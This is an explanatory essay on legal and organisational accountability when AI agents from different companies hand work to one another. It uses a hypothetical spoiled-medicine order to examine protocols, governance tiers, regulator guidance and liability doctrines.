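# Accountability when AI agents from different organisations work on a shared task

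## Agents from different organisations sharing a task

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model to pursue a goal over several steps, acting on other computer systems. Companies use agents to answer customers, process insurance claims, write code and negotiate with suppliers. When companies that do business with each other all use agents, a job can pass from one company's agent to a second company's, and then to a third's. Each company sees only its own part of the work. If the result is wrong and somebody suffers a loss, the question of accountability is who has to explain the error and who has to compensate for the loss when no company was in charge of the whole job.

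### Agents and delegation

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent by its loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its tools, observes the result, and repeats. A program that sends one prompt to a model and prints the reply is not an agent because it has no loop. The software around the model turns the model's text into actions, such as a database query or a payment, and turns the outcome back into text for the model to read. This software can also stop and ask a human for approval. Reid and colleagues caution that saying an agent "plans" or "negotiates" describes output that would accompany planning or negotiating in a person, and leaves open whether anything like understanding produces it.

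A single agent can involve several parties. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. The developer is the organisation that built the agent or the language model inside it, and these may be different companies. For example, a hospital might deploy a booking agent that a start-up built on a model from OpenAI. Where a vendor runs the agent or its model, Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and the deploying organisation as jointly deploying one agent. The harder cases arise when that agent deals with an agent deployed by someone else.

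Large tasks often go to more than one agent. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) describe an arrangement in which the principal gives the task to an orchestrating agent, which divides it and assigns the parts to agents with narrower jobs. To plan a trip, for example, an orchestrating agent might assign the flights to one agent and the hotels to another, check that the dates fit, and return a single itinerary. Each point at which one agent passes work, information or authority to another is a handoff, and a sequence of handoffs is a delegation chain.

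The principal normally writes only the first instruction in the chain. That instruction is always incomplete because, as Gabison and Xian point out, it would take far too much effort to anticipate every situation the agents might meet. Later agents work from what the previous agent passed on, which may be less than the principal wrote and is certainly less than the principal had in mind. Reid and colleagues note that these agents also tend to assume somebody authorised the request.

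### The clinic's order

Suppose a clinic orders $100,000 worth of refrigerated medicine through a purchasing company. The purchasing company's orchestrating agent passes the order to a distributor's agent, which finds the stock and passes the transport to a carrier's agent.

The medicine order has a Friday deadline, which the purchasing company takes to mean the day the goods arrive and the distributor takes to mean the day they leave the warehouse. The distributor's agent therefore books a truck for Friday, and the journey takes longer because it runs into the weekend. On the way, the carrier's agent calculates from the container's sensor readings that the cooling will run out before the truck reaches the clinic. It doesn't report this to anyone, and the medicine arrives spoiled.

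The purchasing company's log shows an order with the right date, the distributor's shows dispatch on the deadline, and the carrier's shows a delivery and a temperature forecast that nobody outside the carrier has seen. No agent crashed and no intruder interfered. The clinic has dealt only with the purchasing company, which has a contract with the distributor. The distributor has a contract with the carrier. Both contracts were written with human staff in mind, and no rules about agents bind all three companies.

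### What passes between the companies

Agents need common formats to reach anything outside their own company's software, and two open standards provide them. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It connects an agent to tools and data by letting the agent send a request with specified inputs and get a result. For example, the distributor's agent could use it to look up stock in a warehouse database, and the carrier's agent could use it to read the temperature sensor. In April 2025, Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which one agent uses to give another agent a job.

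Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a developer's guide to the current version, reduces A2A to four objects:

- An agent card is a file, normally at a fixed address on the company's website, that states what the agent is, what it can do, how to reach it and how to log in.
- A message carries text, files, links or structured data.
- A task is the unit of work. It has an identification number, a history and a state. The agent may be working on it or waiting for more information, for instance, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.
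- An artifact is whatever the task produced.

In the clinic's case, the purchasing company's agent would fetch the distributor's card, send a message containing the order, and receive a task number. It would then track the task's state, either by checking at intervals or by having the distributor's agent notify it. On Friday evening the state would change to "completed", with a dispatch note as the artifact.

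A2A's designers assumed that the agent at the other end is opaque. The agent that sends the work does not learn which tools, memory, model or internal plan the other agent uses. According to Ghumare, it gets a card, a task number and the states the task goes through. When the distributor's agent engages the carrier's agent, it opens a separate task, which the purchasing company's agent cannot see unless the distributor's agent passes something back. There are decent commercial reasons for this, since few distributors would want a customer's software to read the prices they pay their suppliers.

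A2A can deliver the word "deadline" intact, in a correctly labelled field, while the two companies mean different days by it. Reid and colleagues use the same word to illustrate the problem. The carrier's agent could attach a warning to a status update, but the four objects don't require it to.

Companies have been quick to back A2A. Google gave it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, with Amazon's cloud division, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding members, and two months later IBM merged its competing protocol into it. By August 2026, when the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, Ghumare counted more than 150 supporting organisations. The number of supporters doesn't show how much traffic A2A carries, which is harder to establish.

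### Accountability and three neighbouring ideas

People use "accountable", "responsible" and "liable" more or less interchangeably, and in a case like the clinic's the differences matter.

The usual definition of accountability comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a board of directors or a customer. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On this definition, a company that publishes a frank report on its own mistakes is not yet accountable for them, because nobody is in a position to question the report or act on it.

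An AI agent cannot be the actor who is held accountable. It can produce an explanation, but consequences do not work on it. Reid and colleagues observe that an agent's identity is transient and that dismissal and liability do not deter it. They conclude that each agent should have an identifiable party who answers for what it does. This limits the candidates to people and organisations, but it does not settle which of them should answer when three agents contributed to the same loss.

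Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and philosophers usually make it depend on what a person did, what they knew or should have known, and whether they could have acted differently. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. The law sometimes imposes it on a company that took every reasonable care, so a company can be liable even when nobody in it is to blame. Attribution means establishing which agent, and which organisation behind it, caused an outcome. Reid and colleagues write that this is mostly a matter of keeping records when there is a single agent, but that with several agents somebody may have to reconstruct the chain of events afterwards, and some outcomes have no single point of failure.

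Attribution, liability, blame and accountability can each be present without the others. Suppose an investigator establishes that the carrier's agent had the temperature forecast at two o'clock on Saturday morning and sent it to nobody. That finding would attribute part of the loss to the agent. Whether the carrier must pay depends on its contract and the law. Whether anyone at the carrier deserves blame depends on, for example, whether the engineers who set up the agent had reason to think it would fail to pass on such a forecast. The carrier might also settle with the clinic for the full $100,000 without admitting or explaining anything, which would compensate the clinic but involve no accountability in Bovens's sense.

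### The problem of many hands

The difficulty is older than AI agents. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands. He argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome.

Thompson argued that individuals remain responsible for what they personally contributed, subject to the ordinary excuses of ignorance and compulsion. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything, because that often means blaming someone who neither made the decision nor knew of it. He also rejected holding the group as a whole responsible, because in practice that lets each member escape blame.

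Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Software errors, weak testing, the removal of hardware safety catches and a slow response to the first reports of injury all contributed, and these were the work of different people. Nissenbaum argued that the most direct cause of a harm is often far removed from the important decision behind it, so a search for one culprit tends to find either nobody or the wrong person. She also warned against letting compensation replace accountability, as would happen if the carrier paid without explanation.

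The clinic's loss fits the pattern, but some differences make the problem worse. Thompson's officials all worked for one government, which could order an inquiry and open every file. Here the participants belong to separate companies. Reid and colleagues point out that each company's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary and do not combine with the others' by default. Some of the participants are also software, which nobody can call as a witness. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the work, describes none of the failures as entirely new. But agents make them happen faster and more widely, and leave people fewer chances to catch them before they compound.

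### Who governs the agents

The severity of the problem depends on how much authority the companies share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers according to the least governance that any two agents in an interaction share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. Examples include an internal help desk and a set of coding agents working on a company's private code. If one logistics group had run all three agents in the clinic's order, a manager there could have opened the three logs on Monday morning, found both mistakes, and set one meaning of "deadline" for all three agents.

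Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they either negotiate among themselves or take from whoever runs the platform. No participant controls the whole arrangement. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because an international body set the framework, even though the flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. The clinic's three suppliers could have had such an arrangement, with an agreed vocabulary and a procedure for disputes.

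In an open environment, agents interact without common rules or a governing body. A company cannot assume that a stranger's agent is honest or know whom it acts for, and cannot always tell that it is an agent. The company can restrict its own agent to a few harmless actions, or deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards, though Reid and colleagues describe the infrastructure for doing this as largely immature. The tools that agents pick up during a task may also have no accountable person behind them. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute which found that the share of MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

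The clinic's order is near the open end. The companies know each other and have contracts, unlike strangers on the internet, but no rule covers all three agents, and the purchasing company and the carrier have no agreement with each other.

A company can also change tier without deciding to. If it builds a service for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system contains an agent the company does not govern. Reid and colleagues specifically warn about this, and events since their report came out in August 2026 have made the warning more pressing.

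### How common such work is

Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 organisations had many agents but seldom linked them deliberately, even inside a single company. Coding tools were the main exception, because they start their own worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Agents that dealt with the public had narrow duties, such as extracting figures from documents or answering questions from a handbook. When one of these passed a query to a specialist agent, it included the full context, and often only one agent was active at a time, so there was little room for misunderstanding. The finding that linked agents were rare reflects the impressions of well-placed people, gathered through conversations and not a survey (the acknowledgements thank ten people from industry).

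Agents that dealt with other companies mostly dealt with humans there. Walmart uses agents from a firm called Pactum to negotiate with human representatives of its suppliers, within limits that Walmart sets. Freight operators including DHL and Ryder use agents from HappyRobot to agree rates by phone and email with carriers, whose side is still largely human. These exchanges are similar to the last handoff in the clinic's order, except that the carrier there used an agent instead of a human dispatcher. A dispatcher who noticed that the cooling was about to fail might well have phoned about it.

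Customers have since begun to use personal agents. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta says Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Six weeks later, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, according to Osmonbekov (2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them used it daily, most often for shopping, and the average purchase came to over $200.

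OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, appeared at the end of September. Each dot has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. In December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its Plus plan worldwide and switched them on by default for companies on ChatGPT Enterprise. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television its user has bought, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

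These numbers are large, but they are counts of users and purchases, and an agent can make a purchase without dealing with a second agent. Muse usually deals with a website or a connector, which is a prepared link into another company's software. According to Dynamic Business' *Your next customer might be an AI agent with a budget*, Meta launched Muse in Australia with nine local partners, and there it can complete checkout for goods from Shopify merchants and pay with a single-use virtual card that Stripe limits to the amount the user approved. Meta requires the user to approve every purchase, which at least leaves evidence of who authorised what. This would not have saved the medicine, because the order had the right date on it and the clinic's manager would have approved it.

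Meta wants both sides to use agents, and is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how consumers' agents deal with businesses' agents. Its finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts that adoption "will likely be uneven". Osmonbekov says this is because some businesses are wary of giving up their customer relationships. Although the number of agents that deal with outside companies has grown by millions since August, handoffs from one company's agent to another's have probably grown much less. An order like the clinic's, which passes through three companies' agents with no person between them, is not yet common practice, though someone is now building every link in it.

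### Four views

People disagree about who should answer for the clinic's $100,000 loss and what would have to be in place before anyone could. One view is that each organisation answers for its own agent, much as it would for its own staff. The carrier would then answer for the missing warning, and the other two companies for whatever each contributed to the confusion over the date. Others would extend liability along the whole chain, so that the clinic can recover its loss without first working out whose agent did what. A third group would start with ways to identify agents and record what they do, arguing that nobody can fairly assign fault until they can show which agent acted, for whom, and on what information. A fourth view is that organisations need shared rules for how their agents deal with each other, and somebody to run those rules, because no company acting alone could have settled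 what "deadline" meant to the other two.

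## The view that each organisation answers for its own agent

If each company answers for its own agent, the clinic's loss calls for no new kind of responsibility or defendant, even though the other companies' agents make the facts harder to establish. UK regulators and the California legislature have taken roughly this position, and a Canadian tribunal and a German court have ruled similarly.

### Why the deployer

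The deployer chose to give the job to an agent rather than a person or a simpler program, and it keeps whatever the agent saves. It also controls what the agent can reach, such as the accounts it can spend from and the outside companies it can deal with. Nobody else is as well placed to prevent an accident. The developer of the language model probably doesn't know that anyone uses it to book refrigerated trucks, and the clinic can't inspect the carrier's software. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called a party in the deployer's position the cheapest cost avoider. He argued that the law should usually put the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent the next one.

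Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that if using software freed companies from liability, they would have a reason to replace careful people with error-prone software. A company is already liable for errors in the summaries it pays people to write, and is bound by contracts that its human representative signs. Schneier and Sanders accept that holding companies liable for their AI in the same way might make some products unprofitable, including AI lawyers and doctors, and they are content with that.

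In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI-written summaries in its search results. Google had argued that users could check the summaries for themselves, but the court called them "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

There is some disagreement about whether an AI agent resembles an employee, a representative or a tool. In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for somebody else, and software is not a person. The law firm Bristows, in *Spotlight on agentic AI*, treats it as an open question whether AI agents are agents in this sense. The answer affects which defences a deployer has. If a human representative exceeds their authority, the company can sometimes disown the resulting deal. A tool has no authority to exceed, so treating an AI agent as a tool leaves the deployer with fewer defences in a contract dispute. In a negligence claim, the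 same treatment can help the deployer. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer did nothing wrong, whereas somebody hurt by a tool usually has to show that its user was careless or that the tool was defective.

### The defence that the software acted alone

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline actually required passengers to ask for the discount before they flew, and it refused to pay. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed the link it gave him to the correct policy. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on the same subject, recounts the case.

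British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments in February 2024. It found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Kirsten Thompson, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, 2024). Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with fees. The legal test was negligent misrepresentation, which the tribunal could apply without any theory of what the chatbot was. According to the law firm Lerners, the claimant has to show a duty of care, an untrue statement, negligence in making it, reliance on it, and a loss.

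The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. The case involved one company, one chatbot and one customer, who had the chatbot's answer in writing. The ruling is good evidence that a company can't deny responsibility for its own software, but hardly any evidence about what happens when three companies' software contributes to a loss.

California then put the same principle into a statute, AB 316. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) announced the signing of the bill, which Krell wrote, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had ever won with that argument.

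Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed an earlier version of the law. They feared that courts would read it as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence about whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm or whether somebody else was at fault. The enacted law expressly allows both kinds of evidence and leaves the victim with the same burden of proof as before.

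If the clinic sued all three companies in California, AB 316 would stop each company from blaming its own software, but each could still blame the others. The carrier could not defend itself by saying that its agent had failed, of its own accord, to report the temperature forecast. But it could say that the distributor's agent had sent the truck too late, and the distributor could say that the purchasing company's order was ambiguous.

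In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan objects that the statute does not specify which company loses the defence when several companies' systems interact.

However, the wording covers every defendant who used AI, so all three companies would lose it. Her stronger point is that the clinic would still have to prove what each company's agent contributed, and the statute does not help it do so.

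### Contracts that software makes

A company can be bound by a contract that no human read. The main authority for this rule in the United States is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two companies' programs can form a contract even if nobody at either company knew about it or reviewed the terms. The drafters wrote in their comments that a program is a tool of whoever uses it. They also foresaw programs that would act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the statute's definition of "electronic agent" if such programs arrived.

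The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Under it, the parties can agree on whose action a system's output counts as. If they have no such agreement, the output is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. If a system does something that its user could not reasonably have expected, and the other side knew or should have known this, the other side may not rely on that action. So a supplier whose agent sold a $100,000 consignment for $100 would have a defence against a buyer who tried to enforce the sale. The model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

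In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led two trading programs to agree a price about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange cancelled the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the cancellation was a breach of contract. To decide whether the winning side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges asked what the programmer knew and intended, since the program couldn't know anything. That test works for a program that follows fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to a language model, whose developers and deployers often can't predict what it will output.

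In the clinic's case, these rules would establish that the order bound both the purchasing company and the distributor, but not what "deadline" meant. American courts generally ask whether one side had reason to know what the other meant, and if so they adopt the other side's meaning. If neither side had reason to know, there may have been no agreement on the point. A court would therefore want to know what the people who set up the distributor's agent understood about the purchasing company's orders, which may be very little.

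### What the UK regulators have said

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, states this view plainly in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. A supplier can promise to cover these costs, but SCL's *When AI Acts* points out that such a promise does not remove the business's liability to the regulator.

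The CMA expects a business to test an agent before use, tell customers they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, check the agent's work regularly, and fix problems quickly. One of its examples is an agent that handles refunds. Someone with suitable experience should read the agent's exchanges with customers, and if the agent keeps failing to apply the shop's extended returns policy, the business should promptly change its instructions. In a separate research paper, the CMA considers a personal agent that shops and switches providers for its user. According to the law firm Ashurst, the safeguards the CMA proposes include accepting liability for what the agent does and requiring the agent to obtain confirmation.

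Three weeks after the CMA's guidance, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published a longer paper, *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). The forum's members are the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the communications regulator Ofcom. The four regulators agree that existing rules cover agents and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce its deployer's duty to comply with those rules. They present the paper as a contribution to debate and caution readers not to take it as policy.

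The regulators also warn that an error by one agent can spread through connected systems until nobody can tell where it began. When agents combine data from several sources, it can be unclear which company is responsible for the data. Consumers may not know which company to complain to. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) finds an unresolved tension, because the regulators call the existing rules adequate and then describe harms unlike those the rules were written for. The firm thinks contracts will have to fill the gap. But most of the regulators' worries concern proof, and a rule about who is responsible can be sound even when breaches are hard to prove.

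By the autumn, consumers' own agents had become the more urgent subject. On 30 October the four regulators published the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which explains how existing law applies to these agents. The DRCF (2026) also published the regulators' letter of 16 November to the Chancellor and other ministers, which described their work and what they expected of firms launching such products. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that firms had not consistently approached them early or openly. He adds that no senior figure in government had set out how personal agents should deal with public services, where a mistake could do someone much more harm than the loss of a refund.

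The FCA followed on 23 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Obligations under it stay with the firm and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The regulator is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or make investments rather than only give information, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Firms have to work out which of these activities need authorisation.

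Little of this would help the clinic directly. The CMA's guidance concerns consumers, and the clinic is a business. The order involved no financial advice and probably no personal data. The clinic would have to rely on its contract and the general law of negligence, and no regulator would investigate on its behalf.

### What a deployer has to do

A company that answers for its agent needs some way to control it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a voluntary framework for this in January 2026. Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework specifically for agentic systems. The authority asks organisations to limit the risks before they deploy an agent, keep people meaningfully accountable for it, build in technical controls, and equip users to use it responsibly.

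Accountability inside a company starts with a named owner who knows what the agent is for, has the power to switch it off, and has to explain its conduct when something goes wrong. British financial firms already work this way under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes individual executives answerable for particular parts of the business. Without an owner, the problem of many hands reappears inside the company, with the engineers, the purchasing department and the software vendor each responsible for a part.

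The owner then decides what the agent can access. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its job requires. For example, a distributor's agent that looks up stock might need to read the warehouse database but not change it or open the payroll. The principle is old advice in computer security, and six national cybersecurity agencies applied it to AI agents in joint guidance in spring 2026. The DRCF compares it to how companies already tier their employees' access, and notes that data protection law requires something similar for personal data. Least privilege also limits the damage if an outsider tricks the agent with instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection).

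The deployer can require a person to approve consequential actions. The regulators recommend clear thresholds for seeking approval, such as when the agent would have to enter payment details. If the thresholds are too low, people tire of the requests and approve them without reading, which the regulators call "consent fatigue". When a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, the Information Commissioner's Office expects the reviewer to be genuinely able to step in.

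Spending limits need less attention from people. The DRCF describes a retailer's agent that can issue refunds and vouchers up to a preset amount and passes anything larger to a member of staff. The payment system should enforce the limit, so it holds even if the agent ignores its instructions. The single-use card that Meta's agent uses in Australia works this way. A deployer should also cap the total for a day or a week, since an agent with a limit of $500 per purchase can still make a thousand purchases.

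### Applying the controls to the clinic's order

These controls would have helped the clinic less than one might hope. The purchasing company's spending limit might have sent a $100,000 order to a manager for approval, but there was nothing wrong with the order. At the distributor, a manager asked to approve the truck would have seen a Friday deadline and a Friday dispatch, and approved it. Review within one company is poor at catching a misunderstanding between two companies, because the reviewer understands "deadline" in the same way as the agent.

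Approval rules would not have prevented the carrier's failure, because they apply when an agent tries to do something, and the carrier's agent did nothing. Least privilege might even have contributed, if the carrier had given its agent no permission to message anyone outside the company. The carrier needed an alarm, separate from the agent, that phones a dispatcher whenever the forecast shows the cooling running out before arrival. Such alarms are cheap and old-fashioned, and a carrier of refrigerated medicine without one would have trouble persuading a court that it took reasonable care.

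The view works fairly well for the forecast, because the carrier had the information, controlled the agent and could have prevented the loss. It works less well for the date, because the purchasing company and the distributor can each show that its agent did exactly what its own staff would have done.

### Agents that the deployer never chose

Srinivasan mainly objects that a deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf. An orchestrating agent can pick other agents while the task is running, and no person chooses the combination. The purchasing company chose the distributor but never chose the carrier and couldn't see the carrier's agent. It seems odd to say that a company controls its agent's work when it can't list which agents did it. Srinivasan concludes that lawmakers should require records at every handoff and say how the developers involved share liability.

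One reply is that some duties don't depend on this knowledge. If the purchasing company promised the clinic usable medicine by Friday, it broke that promise no matter whose agent was at fault. Under ordinary contract law, a company that delegates work remains liable for the result it promised. The clinic can recover from the purchasing company, which can claim against the distributor, which can claim against the carrier, so each claimant needs to know only the company it dealt with.

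This depends on what the purchasing company promised. If it promised only to take reasonable care in placing orders, as a broker might, it may have met its obligation. The reply also does not help people who have no contract. A patient whose treatment was delayed because the medicine spoiled would have to sue for negligence, and a company is generally not liable for the negligence of an independent contractor. Courts make exceptions, called non-delegable duties, for particularly dangerous work and certain relationships of care. They have had little occasion so far to decide whether these exceptions cover work that passes between AI agents.

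Another reply is that a company should choose its counterparties with care, and is at fault if it doesn't. Before the distributor let its agent send work to the carrier's agent, it could have asked whether the carrier's agent warns anyone when the cooling is about to fail. It could also have forbidden the carrier to pass the job on without permission. Under EU and UK data protection law, a company that processes personal data for a client already needs the client's authorisation to use a subcontractor, and it remains fully liable to the client if the subcontractor fails. With a similar clause in their contract, two deployers would each know which companies' agents were involved.

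Lewis Silkin reports that many large companies have gone further and now forbid their suppliers to use agentic AI at all. The firm thinks this is too broad, since it rules out even an agent that schedules a supplier's own deliveries and never handles the buyer's data. A more moderate restriction is to let agents deal only with approved counterparties. But then an agent can't hire a cheaper carrier it has just found, and some companies wanted an agent so that it could do that.

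### Human review at machine speed

People also can't check agents' work as fast as agents produce it, as the DRCF observed in its summary of a series of meetings with industry. Suppose the distributor's agent makes 2,000 handoffs a day and each takes three minutes to check carefully. Checking them all would take 100 hours a day, or thirteen people on eight-hour shifts, and the distributor would be better off without the agent. Companies that responded to the regulators' call for evidence raised a similar problem with monitoring every step, and proposed that oversight focus on outputs and outcomes.

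Thresholds reduce the number of checks. If the distributor reviews only orders above $50,000, and there are twenty a day, one person can review them in an hour. But the smaller orders go through unchecked, and an error that affects all of them, such as a wrong reading of "deadline", can do a lot of damage before anyone notices a pattern in the complaints. Checking a sample afterwards helps with errors that a reviewer can recognise, but only after the orders have shipped.

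The remaining option is to keep the agent's job narrow enough for the company to supervise. Narrow jobs were already usual for the public-facing agents that Reid and colleagues heard about, and the DRCF placed most working systems at the level of assistants or operators, which carry out a limited task that somebody has authorised. The distributor could have its agent find the stock and a person arrange the transport. That person would probably phone the carrier to ask when the truck would arrive. The call would add almost nothing to the cost of shipping a $100,000 consignment of medicine, but for a $40 parcel it could easily cost more than the carrier earns on the delivery.

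## The view that liability should extend along the whole chain

A deployer can test its own agent, limit what the agent can reach and vet the companies it deals with, but it can't test in advance a combination of agents that formed only when the order came in. Some lawyers therefore want the clinic to be able to claim from any company whose agent contributed to the loss, and some would also let it claim from the companies that developed the agents. The liable companies would then settle their shares among themselves.

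The argument rests on how quickly such chains can form. A manufacturer of refrigerated trucks picks a cooling unit months in advance, tests it with the rest of the truck and signs a contract with the supplier. An orchestrating agent can pick a partner in seconds for a single job, which Srinivasan calls an "emergent runtime decision". Rules written for one deployer and one agent don't cover the combination of agents. The confusion over the clinic's date arose from combining the purchasing company's agent with the distributor's, though each would probably have passed a test on its own.

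Srinivasan considers three doctrines that American courts might apply to a chain of agents, and finds difficulties with all of them.

### Component parts

In American product liability law, the company that assembles a product is liable for defects in the whole product, including the parts it bought from others. The maker of a part is liable if the part was defective, or if the maker played a substantial role in fitting it into the product and this made the product defective. A company that sells a sound valve is not liable just because someone else put it in a badly designed boiler. The injured person generally has to prove a defect but not carelessness. Gabison and Xian note that the injured person can claim against anyone in the supply chain.

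If a court treated the three agents as parts of one delivery system, it would have to identify the assembler. Srinivasan points out that the obvious candidate, the developer of the orchestrating agent, never specified which parts to use and took no part in the assembly. Suppose a start-up wrote the purchasing company's agent. The start-up had probably never heard of the carrier, but it sold software designed to find and engage other agents. A court could reasonably hold a company that sells an automatic assembler responsible for what the software assembles.

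Proving a defect would be harder, because the distributor's agent and the purchasing company's agent each read "deadline" in a normal way. American courts also haven't settled whether software is a product or a service. Gabison and Xian describe this as a question of fact in each case, and think agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. Someone harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence, which removes the main advantage of suing under product liability.

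### An employer's liability for its agents

Lawyers call an employer's liability for its employees' wrongs at work *respondeat superior*. Srinivasan argues that it requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that nobody can show such authorisation once agents delegate across company boundaries. This overstates the requirement, because a courier company is liable when its driver speeds on a delivery, even though it never authorised speeding.

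The more serious difficulty is that another company's agent may not resemble an employee. Courts ask how much control the hirer had over the way the work was done. A hirer who sets only the result has engaged an independent contractor and is usually not liable. The distributor's agent told the carrier's agent what to move, where to take it and by when, but not how to monitor the cooling, so the carrier looks like a contractor.

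Gabison and Xian add two ways in which a principal can be liable for its own carelessness: choosing an agent without reasonable checks (negligent selection) and failing to monitor it (negligent supervision). They think that a person's choice of the first agent falls under negligent selection, while that agent's later choices of other agents are more likely to count as negligent supervision by the principal. The law expects more supervision when the risk is greater, so an agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs more than one that books a holiday. By that standard, the clinic could argue that the purchasing company should have monitored where a $100,000 order of medicine went after it left the company.

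The complexity of a chain can sometimes help the victim. According to Gabison and Xian, if a system is too opaque for anyone to explain, a court may infer carelessness from the harm itself. Medicine that arrives warm in a refrigerated truck could well justify that inference. Traditionally, the defendant must have controlled whatever caused the harm, which is hard to show when three companies were involved. But in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendectomy with an injured shoulder, and the California Supreme Court applied the inference to all the doctors and nurses who had charge of him while he was unconscious. They had to explain what happened because he couldn't. The clinic was in much the same position, because it couldn't watch what the three agents did.

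### Joint wrongdoers

Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, when the wrongful conduct of several parties produces one indivisible harm, each of them is liable for all of it. The parties need not have acted together or even known of each other. Two careless drivers who collide and injure a pedestrian can each owe the pedestrian full compensation. The spoiled medicine seems to be an indivisible harm too, since the late dispatch and the unreported forecast ruined the same crates.

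Srinivasan believes that missing records would largely defeat this doctrine. Without a record of what passed between the agents, the victim faces a "near-impossible task" in showing which agent caused the harm, and the court has no evidence for dividing the fault. Gabison and Xian expect nearly the opposite, because courts dislike estimating each provider's contribution. When courts cannot separate the causes, they hold everyone liable for the full amount, which also avoids a dispute between expert witnesses.

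These predictions concern different stages of a lawsuit. The clinic first has to show that a company was at fault and that its fault contributed to the loss. Missing records cause the most difficulty at this stage. If the clinic succeeds, joint and several liability means it doesn't have to show how much each company contributed.

Courts have occasionally helped victims there too. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired towards a third man and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from, so the California Supreme Court made each hunter liable unless he could show that the pellet wasn't his. But both hunters had plainly been careless, whereas the clinic would have to show carelessness using logs that belong to the companies it is suing.

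### What the clinic would recover

Suppose the clinic can sue all three companies, and a court assigns 20% of the fault to the purchasing company for the ambiguous order, 50% to the distributor for the late dispatch, and 30% to the carrier for the unreported forecast. The distributor is insolvent and can pay nothing.

Under proportionate liability, each company owes only its own share. The purchasing company pays $20,000 and the carrier pays $30,000. The clinic recovers $50,000 and loses the rest, although it did nothing wrong.

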